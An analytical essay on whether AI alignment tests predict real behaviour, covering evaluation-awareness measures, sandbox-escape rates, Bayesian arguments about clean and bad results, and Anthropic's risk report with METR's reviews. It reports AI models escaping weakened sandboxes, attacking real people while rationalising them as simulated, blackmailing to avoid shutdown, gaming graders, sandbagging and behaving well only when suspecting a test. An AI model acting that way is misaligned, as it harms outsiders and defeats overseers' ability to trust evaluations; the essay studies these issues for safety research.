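The simplest measure is to count how often a model mentions that it may be being tested in the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This method misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's awareness is "not always verbalized". The count can also change for unrelated reasons. According to notes also called *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made about 30 per cent more comments about being evaluated than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased refusals.

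Another method is to ask the model afterwards what the task was for. This can reveal that the model recognised the test without mentioning it, but the question may also prompt the model to guess that the task was a test, even if that idea played no part in what it did.

Researchers can also look inside the model. They record the activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it reads, for texts from tests and texts from ordinary use. In a common version of the method, they subtract one average from the other:

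v = mean(h_test) − mean(h_use)

Here h_test and h_use are the activations for the two kinds of text. Their difference, v, is a direction in activation space. The further a new text's activations lie along v, the more the model's internal state resembles its state during a test. This measure doesn't depend on what the model writes, but v may reflect some other difference between the two sets of texts, such as multiple-choice formatting.

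The measures give very different figures.

| Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Correctly identifying evaluations | 80% |
| Opus 4.6 | Disclosing awareness of being evaluated | 2.3% |
| Mythos Preview | Signs in internal activations of considering a test | About 29% |
| Mythos 5 | Raising an alignment test in its reasoning, unprompted | 2% |
| Mythos 5 | Naming an alignment test when asked | 45% |
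| Mythos 5.2 | Considering that it might be in an alignment test | 96% |

O'Brien reports that in AISI's testing, the rate of correct identifications rose from 72 per cent for the previous model to 80 per cent for Opus 4.6, while the rate of disclosure fell from 11 per cent to 2.3. Researchers would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths if they looked only at what the model disclosed, and that it had risen if they looked only at correct identifications. The two figures probably moved in opposite directions because the first measures whether the model can tell a test from ordinary use, and the second measures whether it mentions doing so.

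The figure for Mythos 5.2 is from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and concerns a pre-release version of the model. It is about 40 times the 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6, but the model is not the only difference between the two figures. "Considering" that something may be a test is a lower bar than disclosing awareness of one. Alignment tests also tempt the model to misbehave, which may make them easier to recognise than other tests. The 2 per cent for Mythos 5 is a closer comparison because AISI again measured how often the model raised the possibility of an alignment test, although it may have used different scenarios. On that comparison, stated suspicion went from rare to nearly universal within a few months.

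### What a rate of 3.1 per cent could mean

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer where a model can work without affecting anything else, and checked whether models would use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

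How much harder depends on two things, which a little algebra separates. Let a be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, and b the share of real uses in which it does. Let m₁ be its rate of misconduct when it suspects a test and m₀ its rate when it doesn't. If nothing else affects its conduct, the rate in the test is T = am₁ + (1 − a)m₀ and the rate in use is U = bm₁ + (1 − b)m₀. Subtracting one from the other gives

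U − T = (a − b)(m₀ − m₁)

The test misleads only if the model both suspects tests at a different rate in real use and behaves differently when it suspects one. A model that suspected a test 96 per cent of the time in real use as well would behave much the same in both settings. Järviniemi and colleagues mention that some models say they are in a simulation even in real use. We therefore need to compare the 96 per cent with the rate in real use, which nobody seems to have published.

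In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 never misbehaves when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real use. If it suspected a test in 96 per cent of the sandbox scenarios, all its misconduct came from the other 4 per cent, and its misconduct rate in those scenarios and in real use would be 0.031/0.04, or 78 per cent. If suspicion makes no difference to its conduct, the rate in real use is 3.1 per cent. For Mythos 5, the worst-case rate is 40 per cent if it suspected a test in 2 per cent of scenarios, and 71 per cent if it did so in 45 per cent. These calculations apply AISI's rates of suspicion to a different test, run by Anthropic, and there is no evidence that the worst case is right. But they show that the fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is compatible with a great improvement and, at the extreme, with no improvement.

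Researchers can vary how test-like a situation seems and see whether the model's conduct changes. This is better than looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, because those runs may be unusual. A model that never comes across the outside credentials can't misuse them and has less reason to suspect a trap, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if it found them.

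### An experiment on 37 open models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, did this in June 2026 with models whose weights anyone can download. They define the safety validity gap as

SVG(S, c₁, c₂) = |S(c₁) − S(c₂)|

S is a measure of safety, such as the refusal rate, and c₁ and c₂ are two contexts that contain the same request but differ in how much they resemble a test. If a model refuses 90 per cent of requests in one context and 70 per cent in the other, the gap is 20 percentage points. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the formula doesn't show which context made the model safer. Nayan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed difference too.

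One experiment tested a single model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on 2,587 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as real and the other as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5 per cent under the real framing to 10.7 per cent under the hypothetical one. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, while compliance hardly changed, going from 11.2 to 11.4 per cent. The hypothetical framing therefore made the model less firm, but not noticeably more helpful to someone with bad intentions. Calling a task hypothetical is also not quite the same as calling it a test, since a person might answer a hypothetical question more freely without suspecting that they were being tested.

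A broader experiment tested 35 models on 200 of HarmBench's requests for harmful help. The researchers put each request in its original form and in four other framings, which gave 140 comparisons between a reframed version and the original. When a language model graded the answers, 21 comparisons showed a significant difference in compliance, but when a simple keyword program graded them, only one did. By the language model's grading, the models complied on average with 18.0 per cent of the original requests, but with 12.2 per cent when the prompt described the situation as real. The keyword program's figures were 17.9 and 17.3 per cent. Anyone relying on that program would have concluded that framing hardly mattered, so this test of a benchmark's validity depended on a good grader, just as the benchmark does. To rule out noise in the procedure, the researchers also repeated identical harmless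 prompts, and the results never differed by more than one prompt in 120.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safe models are, because models comply more once the signs of a test are gone. Their averages don't support this very well. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response reduced compliance by 4.8 points, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it by 5.8, so both statements made the models safer by similar amounts. Telling a model that a situation is real may not reproduce a real situation well, since people rarely open a request that way. The largest single increase in compliance was 30.1 points, when the researchers told one mid-sized model that the situation was hypothetical.

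They also altered the activations of Llama 3.1 8B directly. Pushing the model towards the internal state associated with tests raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 7.5 points, and pushing it towards the state associated with real use lowered the rate by about as much. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. For this model, then, m₁ is larger than m₀, and a benchmark it recognised would make it look less safe than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues report the opposite for the frontier models they tested, which were generally less likely to attack when they were aware of an alignment test. A correction for evaluation awareness that works for one model could make the error worse for another.

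### Whether the measures agree

If the measures all captured the same underlying awareness, models that scored high on one should score high on the others. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. With about 34 models, a real correlation of 0.3 would go undetected more often than not, so some of the other pairs may be weakly correlated. But if all six captured the same awareness, most of the correlations should have been far too strong to miss.

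Format explains part of the disagreement. For one measure, models judged whether each of 500 conversations came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which a benchmark-like format was equally common in tests and in real use, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model's fell from 0.676 to 0.508. That model had apparently been recognising the benchmark format, which would be little help in spotting an alignment test made to look like ordinary work.

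Rewording the prompts affected internal readouts less than it affected the models' answers. One model's accuracy at recognising oversight fell from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, while a readout trained on the original wording still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98 or more. This suggests that the information was still present in the model although its answers no longer reflected it. The result doesn't show that the model would use the information when deciding whether to misbehave.

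Models that were better at telling tests from real conversations were less swayed by how harmful requests were framed (a correlation of −0.79). This was the only strong correlation. High evaluation awareness therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's refusal score unreliable. But all the models in the study were small or mid-sized, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for one like Mythos 5.2.

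### SayDo: suspicion in simulated robots

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tests whether models that are safe in conversation are also safe when they control a robot. Each of its 11 tasks pairs a harmless instruction with a danger in the scene. One instruction is to refrigerate anything that needs to be kept cold, but an item on the bench is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for other materials. Alt presented each task in six ways, from a question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. All six versions gave the model the information that revealed the danger.

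Across six models and 11 tasks, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in conversation to 47 per cent in the simulator. Three models with downloadable weights accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, went from 2 to 80 per cent. The other three, including Claude Fable 5.2, showed no measurable change. In 73 per cent of unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the danger before acting, so most of the failures were not due to ignorance.

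In early versions of the benchmark, models that faced the danger straight away often suspected a test. Alt therefore put one or two harmless tasks before each dangerous one and worded the instructions as a busy colleague or relative would. Alt also used a classifier to detect suspicion in the models' visible reasoning. Episodes in which a model stated suspicion were less often unsafe, but suspicion didn't systematically determine the outcome. This evidence is weaker than an experiment that induced suspicion would provide, because a generally cautious model might both suspect tests more often and refuse more dangerous tasks.

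Even so, SayDo gives a reason not to blame every gap between a test and real use on evaluation awareness. DeepSeek's model was far less safe with a robot arm than in conversation. A researcher who removed every trace of a test from the conversation would still have been using conversation to judge how safe the model was with the arm.

### Why a bad result needs fewer assumptions

Suppose a model attacks an outsider during a test. To conclude that it will sometimes do such things, a researcher has to assume that the record is accurate and that the action was what it appears to be. If the model doesn't attack, the researcher has to assume more to conclude that it won't attack in use. The test must have included the kind of situation that would lead to an attack, the model must have been capable of one, and it must not have held back because it recognised the test.

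An example with invented numbers shows how recognising a test affects what researchers can infer from a clean or bad result. In this example, a model is dangerous if it would attack outsiders in real use when its task seemed to require it, and any given model has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous before it is tested. When models don't recognise the test, 90 per cent of dangerous ones and 1 per cent of harmless ones get a bad result. A model with a clean result is then 91 per cent likely to be harmless, and one with a bad result is 99 per cent likely to be dangerous.

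Now suppose that a dangerous model has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the test, and always behaves when it does. It comes out clean with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.91, so after a clean result

Pr(harmless | clean) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.91) ≈ 0.52

This is hardly better than the 0.5 the researcher started with. A dangerous model now gets caught only 9 per cent of the time, but the few bad results remain informative:

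Pr(dangerous | bad) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.90

Because a model may recognize that it is being tested, a clean result is very weak evidence that it is safe, but a bad result is still good evidence of a problem. The July incident is an extreme example because some of the people Mythos 5 targeted were real. It is therefore direct evidence of how the model treated real people, though not of how it would behave with ordinary safeguards switched on.

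AISI's scenarios also offer limited evidence on whether recognising a test always prevents misconduct. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs and, when asked, identified the exercise as an alignment test in 45 per cent. Because these figures total more than 100 per cent, both must have happened in at least 5 per cent of runs, unless the percentages come from different sets of runs. The model may have recognised the test during some of its attacks, or only when asked.

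### The objection that the model thought the scene was simulated

The argument for the asymmetry assumes that harmless models rarely fail. An actor who fires a prop gun on stage isn't showing a tendency to shoot people. If a model attacks only because it takes its victims to be simulated, the attack may similarly be no evidence of what it would do to real ones. Suppose that 30 per cent of harmless models would attack in a scene they took to be simulated, instead of 1 per cent. Keeping the other numbers the same, the probability that a model is dangerous after a bad result falls to

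0.09 / (0.09 + 0.30) ≈ 0.23

After a bad result, the probability that the model is dangerous is lower than the 0.5 the researcher started with, because most dangerous models would recognise the test and behave well, while many harmless ones would play along with the scenario and misbehave. A bad result is therefore more informative than a clean one only if harmless models rarely play along.

The objection is strong for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that in 89 per cent of runs, the model stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true because the whole environment was simulated. Its 32 per cent attack rate still shows that it went beyond its instructions in an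 exercise. It is much harder to say how often it would attack real people, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their replays.

The objection is much weaker for Mythos 5. In the 100 scenarios, it stated in less than 10 per cent of runs that its results were fabricated. During the July incident, according to iTnews, it reasoned at one point that GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably real, although it treated the developers as part of the exercise. In the replays, it kept attacking after edits that led it to say, when asked, that the victim was a real person.

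Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also poor. For example, it noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so this was no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the task continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that favours whatever makes the model's current approach acceptable.

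If they are right, the belief that the scene is simulated doesn't excuse the attack in the way it excuses the actor. Someone who talks himself into thinking that a gun is unloaded whenever he wants to fire it is dangerous because of how he forms that belief. A model with the same habit could conclude in real use that a real victim is simulated. Similarly, in separate incidents that Anthropic analysed in September, Mythos 5 stated that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. It had a better excuse there, since its instructions described a simulation without internet access and Anthropic had connected it to the internet by mistake. But it still acted when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation.

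The evidence for motivated reasoning is incomplete because the maintainer really was human, so good arguments for that conclusion were easy to find and bad ones were unnecessary. A fairer test would include cases in which the target is simulated and the task goes better if the model treats it as real. If the model then made bad arguments that the target was real, it would be much harder to explain them as a general tendency to suspect simulations. The replays were also simulations, so a critic can always say that Mythos 5 detected this without mentioning it. As with Weber's suggestions about how real waves might differ from artificial pulses, this reply becomes less convincing each time it needs a new, invisible difference.

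Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning includes a statement that the scene is simulated. That seems reasonable if evidence can be more or less important. The evidence against Mythos 5 is considerably stronger than the evidence against GPT-6 Astra.

### Which of Wright's conditions fails

For recent Claude models, the no-contrary-evidence condition is hard to meet, because researchers have specific reasons to doubt that a clean result on an alignment test predicts how a model will behave in use. Mythos 5.2 raises the possibility of a test almost every time, and AISI's reading of the transcripts suggests that models generally refrain from attacking when they raise it. Strictly, Wright's condition fails only if there is sufficient reason to believe that the assumption is untrue, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves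 worse in use. But a defeater doesn't have to prove the assumption false, just as a smear on your glasses can give you reason to doubt what you read without proving that you misread it.

A defender of the tests could reply that the measures of awareness have validity assumptions of their own, which are no better established, and that an unvalidated instrument is a poor reason to reject a test. Nayan and colleagues' results make this a serious reply, because the measures don't seem to track one trait. But the doubt about the tests doesn't require much from these measures. Anyone reading the text can see that Mythos 5.2's reasoning mentions alignment tests, just as they can see that a model refused 180 of 200 requests. Nobody has proved how this affects the model's conduct, but a researcher who doesn't know the size or direction of the effect has no basis for assuming that it is zero.

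It is less clear whether the regress condition is met. Someone who checks an alignment test by measuring evaluation awareness has to check that measure with another, and so on, with each measure about as doubtful as the last. If these were the only checks, the condition might be met. But a company could also look at what its model does in ordinary use, which requires no inference from one setting to another. This works best for common misconduct. If a model attacks an outsider in one of every 10,000 tasks, the company has to check about 30,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one attack, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

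Programs can read that many records, but they may miss the misconduct in them. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning presented its actions as acceptable. For rare misconduct with a plausible excuse, there may be no check more secure than the alignment test itself. That would meet only one of Wright's two conditions, so it wouldn't restore researchers' entitlement to assume the test measures what it claims.

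The assumption that a model's conduct in tests predicts its conduct in use is therefore strongest for models like Mythos 5, which seldom mentions being tested. But Mythos 5 often behaves badly in tests, so hardly anyone needs the assumption to see that there is a problem. The assumption is weakest for Mythos 5.2, whose good results mean little without it.

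## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review: relying on tests when deciding to release a model

A company with a new model has to decide what to do with it, even if nobody knows how well its test results predict ordinary use. Anthropic explains its reasoning about such decisions in risk reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which is a tendency to pursue ends that a model's developers didn't intend. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

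### Where the tests enter the argument

Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims. It separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. By its own ratings, the hardest case to guard against is a flaw that is both unknown and pervasive. It considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from such a flaw, compared with "likely" for known or context-dependent ones. The low overall rating therefore depends heavily on the claim that severe misalignment of this kind is "very unlikely" to exist. Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim:

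- Its experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Its experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these particular models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment, which includes tests of the models' behaviour, makes it unlikely.

None of these ratings is as strong as "very unlikely", so the claim depends on combining them. The combination is much stronger than a single reason only if the four reasons can fail independently. Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably comes partly from earlier alignment assessments. If the assessment method can't detect a certain kind of flaw, it would have missed that flaw in the earlier models too, and two of the four reasons would fail together.

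### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, the organisation that compared coding scores with maintainers' verdicts. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

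METR and Anthropic thus agree on the rating but only partly on the reasons for it. Reviewers who agree that a model poses little risk may disagree about a more capable one if some of them relied on the first model's apparent good intentions and others on its limited abilities.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger of AI taking over research and development. In it, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

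An argument from limited capabilities also relies on tests, because researchers need them to establish what the models can't do. Researchers can check capability tests against real work more easily than they can check alignment tests, so METR's reason is probably the more secure of the two for the July models, but it will also go out of date sooner. If the next model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a low rating will have to depend on safeguards and alignment, the parts of the case that METR found weak.

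METR had raised similar doubts before. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how reliably the alignment assessment would detect a problem. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support the argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. A reader who accepts the low ratings therefore needs reasons besides the ones Anthropic published, although these criticisms don't show that the risk was high.

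### How much a clean result is worth

In a July 2026 analysis for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Alexa Pan asks how likely an assessment is to detect a misaligned model. The answer largely determines what a company learns from a clean result, as a calculation shows. Let p be the probability that a model is misaligned before testing, and d the share of misaligned models that the assessment detects. If it never raises a false alarm, then

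Pr(misaligned | clean) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 5 per cent and d is 90 per cent. Of 1,000 such models, 50 are misaligned, and the assessment catches 45 of them. The other five pass, along with the 950 sound models, so 5/955 of the models that pass are misaligned, or about 0.5 per cent. The table gives the results for other detection rates, and for a starting probability of 20 per cent.

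| Share of misaligned models detected | Probability of misalignment after a clean result, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 16.7% |

If a model passes a test that detects 20 per cent of misaligned models, the probability that it is misaligned falls only from 5 to 4 per cent, so the company has learned very little. The starting probability matters as much as the test. A model that starts at 20 per cent and passes a test that catches 90 per cent of cases is about as likely to be misaligned as one that starts at 5 per cent and passes a test that catches half.

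A second test helps if it catches flaws that the first misses. If two tests each detect half of the misaligned models and their misses are independent, passing both reduces the probability that a model is misaligned from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. If they miss exactly the same models, the probability stays at 2.6 per cent, the figure after passing one test, however often researchers repeat them.

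Assuming no false alarms is unrealistic but makes little difference to these figures. If the test with a 50 per cent detection rate also flagged a tenth of aligned models, the probability of misalignment after a clean result would rise from 2.6 to 2.8 per cent. False alarms matter much more after a bad result, where the probability would be about 21 per cent instead of 100. False alarms do happen. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a man's affair to stop him shutting it down. The researchers had set out to get the model to commit blackmail, and kept closing off its other options until it did. UK AISI complained in July 2025 that many such tests lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

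### Estimating the detection rate

METR doubts the detection rate, which is hard to measure because nobody knows how many flaws an assessment has missed. Anthropic discovered one of its own misses by accident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. The search left out some transcripts of tests that Anthropic wrongly believed had no internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

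Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage of the scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found all four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16 (0.5⁴ = 0.0625), and one that catches 80 per cent would do so about two times in five. All four incidents also happened in tests from the same outside partner with the same kind of misconfiguration, so the scan may be much better at finding incidents of that kind than others.

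Researchers can create more cases by training a model to have a known flaw, giving it to auditors who haven't been told what the flaw is, and seeing whether the auditors find it. The method resembles LIGO's planted signals. Safety researchers call these models "model organisms". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that the name refers to fruit flies and other species that biologists study because they are convenient.

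For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to please the automated grader used in its training, including by following the grader's odd preferences, such as one for putting chocolate in recipes. Four teams then tried to work out what the model was doing. The three with access to its internal parameters and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, although a single failure could also be due to the team itself. All four teams were looking for the same flaw, so their success rate doesn't show what share of flaws audits find.

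Companies have used results like these in their safety arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists an alignment audit and a trial with a model organism (a model deliberately given a flaw) among the evidence behind Anthropic's first sabotage risk report. If auditors find a planted flaw, the company learns only that they could detect that flaw in that model with the tools and time they had.

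As with the pulses that calibrated Weber's bars, success with planted flaws carries over to real ones only as far as the two are alike. Suppose that an audit catches 90 per cent of flaws that resemble the planted ones and 10 per cent of those that don't. If w is the share of real flaws that resemble the planted ones, then

d = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)

The detection rate for real flaws is 90 per cent only if all of them resemble the planted ones. It falls to 50 per cent if half do and to 20 per cent if one in eight does. With a 5 per cent starting probability, the remaining risk is therefore 0.5, 2.6 or 4.0 per cent respectively, even though the record on planted flaws is the same. More planted flaws of the same kind would make the 0.9 more precise but wouldn't help estimate w, the share of real flaws that resemble planted ones.

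There are reasons to think that w is well below 1. Researchers can only plant flaws that they have thought of, and they usually do it with a short burst of extra training, whereas ordinary training could produce a flaw gradually. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) discusses how difficult it is to build research models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. Anthropic reasonably uses this as evidence that such misalignment is unlikely to arise by accident, but the difficulty also means that auditors have had few subtle flaws to practise on. A real model might also conceal its flaw. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts that models could deliberately underperform in tests. The error could also run in the other direction, because researchers who want a demanding trial may plant flaws that are harder to find than natural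 ones.

Varying the flaws and the settings can narrow the gap. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use, which removes one difference between testing and deployment. The study still lists the range of its scenarios as a limitation.

The detection rate also depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic (2025) concluded in its pilot report that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that require a long, reliable and well-hidden effort, but less about harms a model could do in one action. A model that works against its developer for months leaves many traces, but tests may never include the rare situation in which a model would take a single destructive action. A company that uses one average figure for d would probably be overconfident about detecting single-action harms.

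### When false reassurance is worse than no test

Wright's value condition is that a misleading test leaves researchers no worse off than no test. They can often meet it, because they may lose only a few weeks' work. It is harder to meet when a company is deciding whether to release a model. Suppose that releasing a misaligned model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly holding back a sound one. If p is the probability of misalignment, releasing is the better choice only when 100p is less than 1 − p, which means p is below about 1 per cent. If the probability starts at 5 per cent and there is no test, the company should hold the model back. A clean result from a test that detects 90 per cent of cases would lower the probability to about 0.5 per cent, and the company should then release the model.

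Now suppose that the company believes its test detects 90 per cent of cases, but it really detects 20 per cent. The company releases the model, thinking that the probability of misalignment is 0.5 per cent when it is really 4 per cent. If a needless delay counts as a loss of 1 and releasing a misaligned model as a loss of 100, the expected loss from releasing is 100 × 0.04, or about 4, compared with 0.96 for holding back. Without the test the company would have held the model back, so trusting the test made the expected loss about four times as high. The value condition therefore fails, and the company is not entitled to assume that the test works.

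The chemical and biological part of Anthropic's August report contains a real example of misplaced reassurance, though from a safeguard rather than a test. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with filters meant to stop them helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on Anthropic's contractors' conversations for the next 11 months. Anyone who assumed during that time that the filters covered all the company's traffic was mistaken, and testing the filters themselves would not have revealed the gap.

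Philosophers of science call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid weighing this risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Similarly, an alignment result might be good enough for choosing which model to study next but far from good enough for releasing one.

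Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by pointing out that scientists choose which mistakes to risk well before they accept or reject a hypothesis. In one of her cases, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumours caused by dioxin. A pathologist who counts borderline slides as tumours will raise more false alarms but miss fewer cancers. Someone who grades a model's transcripts faces the same choice when the model does something odd that may be misconduct. The score that executives see when they decide on a release therefore already reflects many such choices by the graders.

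Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should give probabilities and leave decisions to others. On this view, METR should estimate the risk, and Anthropic or a government should decide whether it is acceptable. This division of labour is sensible when people can estimate the probability well. But Rudner had already observed that stating a probability means accepting that the evidence supports it. If auditors don't know whether their methods catch 20 or 90 per cent of misaligned models, they can't give the decision-maker a figure of 0.5 per cent without taking a risk of their own. They can give the whole range, from 0.5 to 4.0 per cent, and say which assumptions produce each end.

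### What it costs to wait

Refusing to rely on imperfect tests also has drawbacks, and since every test is imperfect, a company that always refused could never release anything. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a defence of Anthropic's record by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei writes that the company had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. He also says that the company's biology filters miss very little, but as a result block a significant number of legitimate requests from biologists. Amodei was answering a critic and had an interest in presenting these as sacrifices, and thezvi thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of the cases he lists. But blocking legitimate requests hinders biologists whatever the company's motives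 were.

The example above can include the harm of holding back a sound model. If that harm were a tenth of the harm from releasing a misaligned one, the company should release whenever the probability of misalignment was below about 9 per cent. If that probability was 5 per cent before testing, the company should release without any test, and a useless test wouldn't change its decision or make it worse off. So the value condition fails only for releases where a misleading result would change the decision for the worse, which is more likely when the possible harm is more serious.

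Delaying a release is also more worthwhile if something useful happens in the meantime. During the Mythos delay, Anthropic gave the models to a limited set of partners so that the partners could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and Amodei says many companies did. A restricted release still relies on tests, but it reduces the harm a bad model could do if the developer was wrong to trust them, and it lets the developer observe the model in real use.

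Models that a company uses only internally also need tests. Anthropic's August report rates catastrophic harm from outside use of its models as less likely than harm from its own use of them. Anthropic's staff give models access to code and research that customers never see. The company doesn't plan to release Model 2, but it still has to judge whether the model is safe to use internally. Release may therefore be too late for the most careful assessment, because by then a model may already have been doing sensitive work for months.

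### Researchers and developers

On Wright's account, an entitlement belongs to a particular inquiry, so different people can have different rights to rely on the same test. Their situations differ in what they can check, how serious the consequences of a mistake would be, and who would bear those consequences.

Researchers who use an alignment test to compare methods are the most justified in taking part of its validity on trust, because little depends on whether it is valid and they may be unable to audit a frontier model. They are less justified if they know that a developer will cite their results to support releasing a model.

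A developer has the weakest claim to assume that its safety tests measure what they are meant to. It can plant flaws in its own models, inspect their internal parameters, and compare test results with records of real use, so it is left with fewer assumptions that it can't check by more secure means. If it is wrong, much of the harm falls on other people. It also has a financial interest in the outcome. Scripps News reported in November that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

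Gasser and colleagues argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the same commercial pressures and institutional incentives shape both AI models and the tests of them. They cite Goodhart's observation that people who know how they will be judged start to optimise the measure and lose sight of its purpose. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately when they wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

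A developer can report a misleading result in good faith. Suppose it tries three versions of an alignment test, each of which would independently catch a misaligned model half the time. Its staff honestly believe that the version on which the model does best is the most realistic, and they report only that result. A misaligned model passes at least one of the three with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, so the reported test in effect detects only 12.5 per cent of misaligned models. If the probability that the model is misaligned was 5 per cent before testing, a clean result lowers it to 4.4 per cent. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but an outsider who sees only the final result can't tell whether a developer has.

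Training can have a similar effect if a developer changes a model until it passes its tests and the changes remove the signs of a problem but not the problem. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure. Alignment researchers read that reasoning to find out why a model acted as it did, but it becomes a less reliable guide if training has rewarded models for reasoning that looks good to a grader.

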